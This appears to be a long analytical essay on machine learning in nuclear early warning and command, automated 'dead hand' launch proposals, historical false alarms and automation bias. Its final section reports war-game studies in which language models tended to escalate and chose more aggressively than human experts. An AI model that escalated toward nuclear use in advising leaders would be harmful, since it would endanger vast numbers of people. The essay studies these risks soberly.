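The best-documented uses are in warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two efforts to add machine learning to the software that already filters American sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It judged whether an object was likely to be a missile from its speed, shape, altitude and other features. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts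 might miss.

Both programmes are real, but Northrop Grumman's was still in development when it was reported, and the Defense Innovation Unit had announced only a plan. Neither proves that machine learning now contributes to a live nuclear alert. Agahi's other examples are things AI could do, such as comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or recognising that a faulty sensor caused an alarm.

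The evidence on AI in intelligence and planning is about conventional war. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon was mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it had used AI to support intelligence and planning against Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, based on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, that the same technology is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

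That is a reporter's inference. The article explains the idea using a 2014 memo in which the heads of the Army and Navy call for "left-of-launch" methods of missile defence, but the quoted passage does not mention AI. The inference is still plausible, because software that can find an Iranian missile launcher can probably be adapted to find a Russian or Chinese one. Once adapted, it would affect the nuclear balance even if no one connected it to the American launch system.

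Scharre and Depp gave only one example of continuing work on AI inside NC3 itself, communications security. Their remark is some evidence, since both follow the subject closely, but they are outside analysts speaking in an interview, and they didn't document a programme. Maintenance gets less attention. Software that predicts which part of a missile or radar will fail next would be an obvious and fairly safe use. Someone is probably trying it, given the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI in office work, but that is also a guess.

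Former officials have been more willing to say how AI should be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than how it is used now. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it is "profoundly wrong" to read American policy as a ban on AI in NC3. He thinks AI has to be used throughout the system and will greatly help early warning, and that the limit applies to the decision to use the weapons. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology took their work on AI in NC3 to a symposium held by US Strategic Command in the summer of 2026. This shows that the people who run the American arsenal are interested in the question, but not that they have adopted the technology.

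Much less is public about other countries. Yarynich said in 2009 that Russia was continuously upgrading Perimeter, but it is unknown whether the upgrades since then include machine learning. China joined the United States in November 2024 in stating that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022. These commitments concern the launch decision and reveal almost nothing about the software that Chinese, British or French forces use for warning or planning. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that how each military is integrating AI is "obviously a well-kept secret". There is even less evidence on India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

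### Taking a back seat, or under way?

Scharre and Depp said in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they added that progress had not stopped. Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already starting to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. These statements are compatible because Scharre and Depp were describing one department's priorities, while Williams was writing about nuclear-armed states in general and did not claim that any of them had made this work a priority.

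Scharre and Depp also draw the boundary of a nuclear system differently from Williams. Suppose the Pentagon buys software that searches satellite photographs for missile launchers, and uses it to plan air strikes on Iran. Scharre and Depp would class this as ordinary intelligence analysis, where the department is adopting AI quickly. Williams counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses that could shape a nuclear decision. If the same software later reports that Russian launchers have left their garages, its output could reach the president in a crisis, and the Pentagon would then have brought AI into nuclear decisions without setting up a nuclear AI programme.

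Williams notes that many of these uses have already appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and calls their potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". That wording is stronger than her evidence. The wars show that the software exists and that commanders want it, but not that it has reached the people who would advise on a nuclear launch. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, six days before her article, is better evidence for her view, although it was about software that the Pentagon had yet to develop.

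### Has any state given AI the authority to launch?

No state is known to have given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The nearest case is the Soviet Perimeter system, and only if Korobushin's description of it is correct. Even then, the Soviet Union would have given launch authority to sensors and fixed rules, not to software that learns from data or assesses a situation.

"Known" is an important qualification, because governments have hidden such a system before. Perimeter had been in service for about eight years when Blair and Yarynich began to publish on it in 1993. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the Soviet Union switched it on, told Thompson more than two decades later that he had never heard of it.

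## Why might a state let a machine launch, and why might it refuse?

Very few scholars have publicly recommended automated launch. The main exception is Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who wrote in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They wanted it for retaliation, because they thought American leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. Such a machine could also be used aggressively, to make nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested that idea on the British public and members of parliament (MPs).

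### Six minutes to decide

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to 30 minutes or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expect new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further. They quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at about five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Slower cruise missiles that fly low and are hard to detect on radar might arrive with almost no warning. If an enemy thinks the president can't recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order in time, it may think a surprise attack would succeed.

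Lowther and McGiffin consider three responses that leave the launch decision to people. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto trucks and trains, but many Americans would die before it retaliated. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could put missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control, though this plan could fail if one power refused to negotiate.

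Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response and direct it. The president would decide in advance which responses were approved for each kind of attack. They stress that this would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the AI would choose the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat.

That difference would make their system more dangerous than Perimeter, which, according to Yarynich, waited for a nuclear explosion and then only passed authority to people. A machine that responds to an inbound threat would launch on warning, with no person to recognise a false alarm.

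Lowther and McGiffin don't hold to the idea firmly, and they argue much harder that there is a problem than that a machine would solve it. Elsewhere in the article they write that AI may be best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose among plans, and that it might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". They also see a problem with training, because the program that mastered the board game Go learned by playing it repeatedly, and nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They end by saying that their main concern is not which option the United States chooses.

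O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published a month later, disputes the problem as well. Russia's Avangard glider rides up on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, but O'Brien points out that it is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance. The Poseidon torpedo could attack ports but not an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do threaten Washington, but they have for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia wants the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Putin has said.

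*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) agrees that gliders are not much faster than older missiles, but argues that they get much closer before anyone detects them, leaving leaders less than ten minutes. Singer and O'Brien may be thinking of different sensors. A glider goes up on a large rocket, and on Blair's timetable an infrared satellite would see its plume within about a minute. Ground radars would pick up a low-flying glider much later than a warhead falling from space. The president would then get the first report as early as with an older missile, but would wait longer for confirmation. A machine with orders to respond quickly would have to act on the first, less certain report.

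At five times the speed of sound, a missile would cover roughly 550 km in six minutes, so a ship, submarine or aircraft would first have to carry it that close to its target. No president could launch silo-based missiles within six minutes, but a missile fired from a nearby submarine already leaves too little time to launch them.

America's own missile submarines would survive an attack, so the main concern is whether anyone would be alive to give them an order. O'Brien lists several cheaper ways to address this. The government could use mobile command posts, spare communications or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. It could also give submarine captains a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. The letter is a form of pre-delegation and carries its risks, but a person still reads it and decides whether the conditions apply.

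O'Brien's best objection is that a machine might have to rely on false or incomplete data. In Go, both players can see every piece. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would have every reason to feed false data to American sensors, and a conventional war might already have destroyed some of them. A machine that treated lost sensors as a sign of attack could launch by mistake, while one that ignored such losses might do no better than the people it had replaced. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but better software can't recover the data lost when a radar is destroyed.

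He does want AI to help analysts connect pieces of intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Lowther and McGiffin, like Straub, want a machine in order to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain. The argument for using one to threaten others goes back to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who was not writing about AI. He wanted to know how a nuclear threat could work against a state that can retaliate, since the target has good reason to doubt a threat that would ruin whoever carried it out. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted America's promise to defend its allies for this reason, and asked whether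 it would "trade New York for Paris".

Schelling argued in 1960 that a state can threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in before anyone falls. Nuclear brinkmanship works the same way, and Schelling called it a "competition in risk taking".

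Suppose A demands the disputed island, which B holds. B would lose 10 by giving up the island and 1,000 in a nuclear war. (These numbers are also invented.) B is better off giving up the island if it thinks keeping it brings more than a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. A can therefore get the island by convincing B that the risk is above 1 per cent, even if B thinks A probably won't attack.

A could raise the risk by putting its missiles on alert, giving launch authority to junior officers or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in each case, unless something malfunctions, a person still has to choose to fire, and B may bet that the person won't. They compare using a machine to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Once A has switched it on, the machine fires when its sensors indicate that B has crossed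 the line, and the prospect of retaliation won't stop it unless its programmers have allowed for that. But A's leaders still have to build the machine and turn it on, and they may have kept a way to turn it off. If B suspects that they have, it may still doubt the threat.

A might also hesitate because of the same calculation. Suppose A gains 10 if B gives in, and loses 1,000 if B resists and the machine fires. Even if the machine never malfunctions, switching it on is worthwhile only if A is about 99 per cent sure that B will give in. Unlike Schelling's climber, a state that has really given up control cannot step back if its opponent resists. The bet looks better to a leader who is already losing a war and expects to lose power with it, because he has less to lose.

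### Three experiments about Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine that Russia, still under Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain is bound to help defend it. In the first version, Putin makes an ambiguous threat. He publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and says that Russia's radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the researchers reminded everyone that Russia has them.

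In the other two versions, Putin explicitly threatens that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has crossed his red line. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

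| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
| What each person read | The ambiguous threat, then one of the explicit ones | The same, with milder wording | All three threats, with the milder wording |
| Did automation raise the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No: 39.1% against 38.5% |
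| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly: 28.2% against 26.3% |

The clearest result is that people took explicit threats in general more seriously than an ambiguous one. In Study 1, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the ambiguous threat, and 56% thought so after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had a downside for Russia, because people saw it as more dangerous and became more willing to raise defence spending.

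Members of the public in Study 1 were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line if they read about the automated system (20%) than if they read that Putin would decide (10.9%). Some of this difference may have come from the wording. The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which rules out any human override. Schwartz and Horowitz called this strong language, since a real system might well have an override, and removed the sentence from Study 2, along with the matching sentence about Putin. People in Study 2 still found the automated threat more believable. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was too uncertain to count as a finding.

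The MPs read the milder wording. They thought nuclear use about equally likely whether Putin or a machine controlled the launch, but they were less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled it. A difference of nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten MPs. On the original seven-point scale, the difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.18 of a point.

This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, with which nobody can bargain, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation could be right, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed both after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't test them. *Putting Armageddon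 on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the effects as "meaningful but modest".

The experiments are decent evidence of how people in a threatened country might react, but much weaker evidence of whether Russia or any other state would build the machine. All the participants were on the receiving end of the threat, so none had to weigh the risk that the system might fire by mistake or that NATO might cross the line anyway. After an explicit threat, 45% of the public sample in Study 1 still supported crossing it. Public opinion is not government policy, but that figure would do little to reassure a leader who needs to be 99% sure that the other side will give in.

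The researchers told people that the machine existed and was running, but a real state would have to announce its machine and prove that it was running, because a secret one, as Perimeter was, deters nobody. Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that any government would share the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Intelligence agencies might find evidence from informants or intercepted messages, and a leader who announced the system in public would stake his reputation on it.

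Schwartz and Horowitz add that a threat can work even if the target isn't fully convinced. That fits the island calculation, where B needs to see only a small risk of war. But if partial belief is enough, A could get much of the benefit by falsely claiming to have the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this incentive to bluff. It weakens the case for real automation, because the bluff carries none of the risk of an accidental launch.

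### Control and testing

In Schelling's argument, leaders give up control so that they can win. But Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices, because they want to control how a conflict escalates. Lin (2025) also notes that nuclear states give high priority to controlling access to their weapons, and thinks AI could strengthen human control in some settings.

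Singer makes the political version of this argument. A leader who let a machine decide whether to launch would give up the most important decision of his or her life, and politicians usually trust their own judgement. He expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should not make this decision. Singer thinks they found this easy to agree on because neither would ever have considered letting it.

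Military organisations have their own reason to refuse, which is that they want weapons that work. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a key obstacle to the American armed forces adopting it. A launch system would be harder to validate than almost anything else, because engineers could test it only on simulated attacks. It would also have to withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it, which Singer notes has proved very difficult for AI in general.

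Singer adds that armed forces don't need AI for nuclear war the way they do for conventional war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and both sides repeatedly had to find moving weapons, attack them and check the results. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. This is a good reason to expect little demand for AI in choosing nuclear targets, but it doesn't address Lowther and McGiffin's concern. They want a machine because the president may have no time to give the order, or may be dead.

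### The states with most to fear

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces, whether for early warning, uncrewed nuclear vehicles or automated launch. He says it is too early to test this prediction properly, and his examples describe how he expects states to behave.

The United States is his example of a confident state, and its senior officials have sounded "far from enthusiastic" about AI in the core of the nuclear system. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also fits the prediction, since they think American retaliation is becoming less certain and they want a machine.

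At the other extreme, Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate, because they may see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable. He doesn't claim that either is building an automated system. A copy of Perimeter would be easier for them to build than Lowther and McGiffin's machine, because it needs sensors only on the country's own territory, not satellites and radars that can track incoming missiles. Pakistan also tried something close to nuclear coercion in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics about nuclear threats treat this as a failure, and a government that blamed the failure on a lack of credibility might find a machine appealing.

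Russia fits the prediction less well. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers to its conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But a state can expect to lose a conventional war and still trust its nuclear forces to survive a first strike. Such a state has little need of a machine for retaliation, though it might still want one to keep NATO out of a war, as in the Estonian scenario.

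The best historical test is the Soviet Perimeter system. Fear of a sudden American strike moved the Soviet Union towards automation, as Horowitz would expect. Some witnesses said that the high command rejected a fully automatic trigger. If they were right, the wish for control prevented full automation. But other witnesses disagree, and this is only one case.

Horowitz also thinks autocrats might accept more risk from AI in their nuclear systems. Dictators often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons or turn against the regime, and algorithms could reduce the number of people between the ruler and the launch. Singer expects autocrats to guard the launch decision more closely than anyone. Both can be right, because a ruler can replace the crew with software without automating the launch decision, which he would keep for himself.

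### Will any government do it?

Singer concludes that no government is ever likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine. His argument about leaders' incentives is strong, but some of his evidence is weak. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But those requests were published, and a government that wanted an automated launch system would be unlikely to seek one publicly. He also notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", which might deter an American president but would not deter Kim Jong Un.

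Other writers defend human judgement on its record or on principle. In *Survival* (2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Nathan Orlando explores the crucial part human judgement has played in averting the use of nuclear weapons. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly reported a warning of American missiles as a malfunction. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, argues that launch decisions should remain with human leaders alone. O'Brien makes a similar point about responsibility, quoting a statement from a 1970s IBM training document that a computer can never be held accountable.

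These are good reasons for a state not to automate its launches, but they may not persuade every state. People can hesitate, which helped Petrov doubt an alarm but also makes a deliberate nuclear threat hard to believe. A government that automated its launches to make its threats more credible would also lose its protection against false alarms, and it might accept that if it were desperate enough.

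Singer's argument is weakest against a dead hand. He writes about leaders who would never surrender the decision to launch, and a reader points out in a comment below the article that he doesn't discuss Perimeter. A dead hand leaves the decision with the leader while he is alive and in contact with his forces. A frightened autocrat could agree with Singer about everything else and still build one if he trusted it to detect his death correctly.

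## Could AI cause a nuclear war while humans keep the decision?

A leader who keeps the launch decision still depends on machines to find out whether an attack has begun. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported attacks several times. People recognised the error each time, using methods that AI could make easier in some cases and harder in others.

### False alarms before machine learning

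On 5 October 1960, an American radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. It had picked up radar waves reflected by the rising moon. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon in the right place for an attack, but its designers hadn't thought of the moon. Accounts of what happened next range from a calm check of the equipment to a "sense of panic". An attack was hard to believe because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

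The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. Screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw what looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked real because NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, was testing software on its computers, and a simulation of a Soviet attack got into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

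Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The screens cleared, then showed long-range missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain the cause in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random.

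Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes officers at all the command posts concluded that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on the screens differed between command posts and did not fit any pattern that an attack would produce. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again.

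Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been serious political tension. Both views fit what happened. The officers caught an incoherent error outside a crisis, which is only weak evidence that they would have caught a coherent one during a crisis.

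One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, told a colleague that his military assistant had woken him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Before anyone had confirmed the attack, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but the date is uncertain. The hour and a number like 2,200 fit June 1980 better, given what the chip was doing.

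The best-known false alarm is the Soviet one of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when a computer analysing satellite data reported, with "high reliability", that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, writes Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, and no radar had confirmed these five. He also doubted the satellite technology, according to Physics Today. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. A satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds, as Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* explains.

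Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Petrov was several layers below the leaders, who would first have issued a preliminary command that only made it possible to send a launch order. They would have sent the order itself only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House, a British think tank, also says that Petrov's report may have prevented the preliminary command. Podvig's account is more likely to be right, because he knows the Soviet procedures in detail. But he is describing what the leaders had planned to do, and they might have acted differently in an emergency.

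In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's processed warning with data they received directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Software that merged all the data into one assessment would remove that check, unless its designers kept the separate feeds visible. Knowing what an attack should look like was a less reliable check. It helped the officers in June 1980 and Petrov in 1983, but in November 1979 it made the false alarm more believable.

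### A program that looked for danger

The Soviet Union also tried to use a computer to predict an attack before any missile was launched. The KGB, its main intelligence service, ran a program called VRYAN or RYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a description from a declassified American report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). VRYAN weighed more than 40,000 pieces of data and looked for situations in which Soviet decline might tempt the United States to strike first. More than 200 KGB employees worked solely on entering new data. The data included 292 "indicators" that agents abroad reported, according to Steve Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (2021).

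VRYAN didn't control any weapons, but the board's report describes the Soviets as "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare of the early 1980s. The danger lay in the program's assumption that Soviet weakness gave America a reason to attack. Under that assumption, a bad year for the Soviet economy would raise the estimated risk of attack even if nothing had changed in Washington. Agents ordered to look for signs of an attack would also tend to find some. Both biases are inferences from the program's design, because published descriptions of VRYAN don't identify specific reports that were wrong.

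It is also unclear how much the program changed anyone's mind. Documents from the National Security Archive show that in 1983 senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. Other documents there suggest that some of them were making a show of fear to gain advantages, such as stopping the deployment of American missiles in Europe. According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, the KGB was already using a computer program for an assessment in early 1981, when the war scare was just beginning. So VRYAN may have turned fears the leaders already had into a number, which would have looked like independent evidence.

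### Why an alarm is usually false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 daily assessments, and the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. The table shows four variations of this example.

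| Change to the invented example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Better software cuts false alarms to 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| A second, fully independent detector of the same quality also raises the alarm | 91% |
| A second detector also raises the alarm, but it repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| One detector, on a day when the chance of an attack really is 1 in 100 | 91% |

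A second detector helps a lot, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In November 1979 the false attack appeared at several command centres at once, but this confirmed nothing because they were all showing data from NORAD's computers. Two AI programs trained on the same simulated attacks could also fail together, even if one analysed satellite images and the other radar signals.

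The last row shows why a program like VRYAN could be dangerous even if it isn't connected to any sensor. A leader who wrongly believes that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100 will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. If the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, the alarm is 99 per cent likely to be false.

Real warning crews see far more alarms than the invented detector would produce. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences that officers called to evaluate possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. One of those four concerned real missiles that a Soviet submarine force had fired in training. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

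### Error rates that nobody can measure

The invented example assumes that somebody knows how often the detector is wrong. Engineers could estimate the rate of false alarms by running new software on live data, since every alarm on a peaceful day is false. But to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 days, they would have to run the software for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a single false alarm. A major software update would restart the count. Data from peaceful years also include few of the conditions of a crisis, such as jammed sensors, destroyed radars and missile forces on the move.

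Nobody can measure from experience how many attacks the software would catch. Missile tests provide real recordings of launches, and by 1980 American satellites were already comparing what they detected with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but a mass nuclear attack exists only in simulations. A program that catches 99.9 per cent of simulated attacks could catch a much smaller share of real ones if an enemy attacked in a way that the simulations' designers hadn't imagined.

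Training a program on simulated attacks could also make a false alarm more convincing. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack. A program trained on similar simulations would probably have classified it as real with great confidence.

### Too much trust and too little

Human judgement protects against such errors only if people are willing to doubt the machine. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with an automated aid made two kinds of error that a warning officer could also make. An officer could overlook a launch because the software failed to flag it (an error of omission), or report an attack because the software wrongly flagged one (an error of commission). Errors of commission are more worrying for nuclear war, and the participants made them even when the aid's advice contradicted their training.

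*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also cites the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The case resembles nuclear warning more than the laboratory task does, because trained crews had to decide quickly whether something in the sky was an enemy. But a Patriot crew can fire within moments, whereas a nuclear alarm has to pass through several levels of command. That gives more people a chance to notice an error, although each may assume someone else has already checked.

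Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. In the first, people think it works better than it does, and automation bias is most dangerous. In the second, the technology has improved but people trust it less than they should, perhaps because of earlier accidents. He calls this a trust gap and compares it to Union generals keeping their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles during the American Civil War when better ones were available. In the third, calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with what the technology can do.

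A trust gap is also dangerous, because an officer who distrusts good software might ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater had a related worry about whether crews who had just dealt with stray data could have handled a real attack that followed. But Horowitz also thinks a little excess doubt could be useful in missile warning to guard against automation bias. Petrov's doubts about the satellites, for example, helped him reach the right answer.

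The third stage is the hardest to reach in nuclear warning because calibration requires feedback. Patriot crews can learn from exercises and many real engagements. Warning officers can learn how often their software raises false alarms, but they will probably never see how it performs in a real attack. Frequent updates could also return them to the first stage, with a new version they know only by reputation. Horowitz recommends training and cites his research with Lauren Kahn, which found that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to trust it too much. Training can teach officers how such software typically fails, but it cannot provide a record of how their software performs in real attacks.

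### When conventional war speeds up

AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war by speeding up a conventional one. Suppose A uses AI to find and strike B's airfields, radars and command posts in two days instead of two weeks. B's leaders may fear that they will lose the war, and their ability to give orders, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning or pre-delegation. B would then have to act on the first report from its sensors just after A had destroyed some of them. Its leaders would also have good reason to expect a nuclear attack, so they would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

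Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, could put leaders under similar pressure. According to Horowitz, AI is different because it combines speed with the temptation to leave the judgement to an algorithm. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People in a hurry rely more on intuition, so they are less likely to question a machine's output.

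Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt this argument. Nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. If B's submarines are safe at sea and can still receive orders, B can lose every airfield without having to launch nuclear weapons early. The argument is stronger if B's conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communication lines, because AI would then shorten the time B has to work out whether A meant to attack B's nuclear command.

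### How AI could prevent a mistake

Better software could also make a mistaken launch less likely. Tired and undertrained people make mistakes, and a program that recognised launches faster would leave leaders more time to think. On Blair's timetable, perfect software could cut about three minutes from the time between the satellite's first detection and the warning teams' assessment, giving the president ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. That would be a large improvement, but radars still couldn't confirm an attack until the missiles came into view.

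The response to the errors of June 1980 supports the case for software. NORAD added programs that checked whether an outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. It also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display that showed its officers what they were sending to other command posts, which they previously had no way of knowing. These ordinary programs and equipment dealt with the problem without taking any decision away from people. A modern program might also learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, although its designers would first have to know about the problem or collect enough examples.

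Fewer false alarms could make the remaining ones more dangerous. In the invented example, cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 means one occurs about every 27 years instead of every 2.7. Most officers would never see one, so they would have good reason to trust the system. Yet 91 per cent of alarms would still be false. Software is most useful when it looks for errors and shows officers the evidence behind its assessment. Using it to replace the comparison between separate sensors that ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 is riskier.

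### Language models in nuclear war games

Warning software is meant to detect whether an attack has begun. A leader might also ask a large language model how to respond, and researchers have begun to test how such models behave in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how aggressive current models are.

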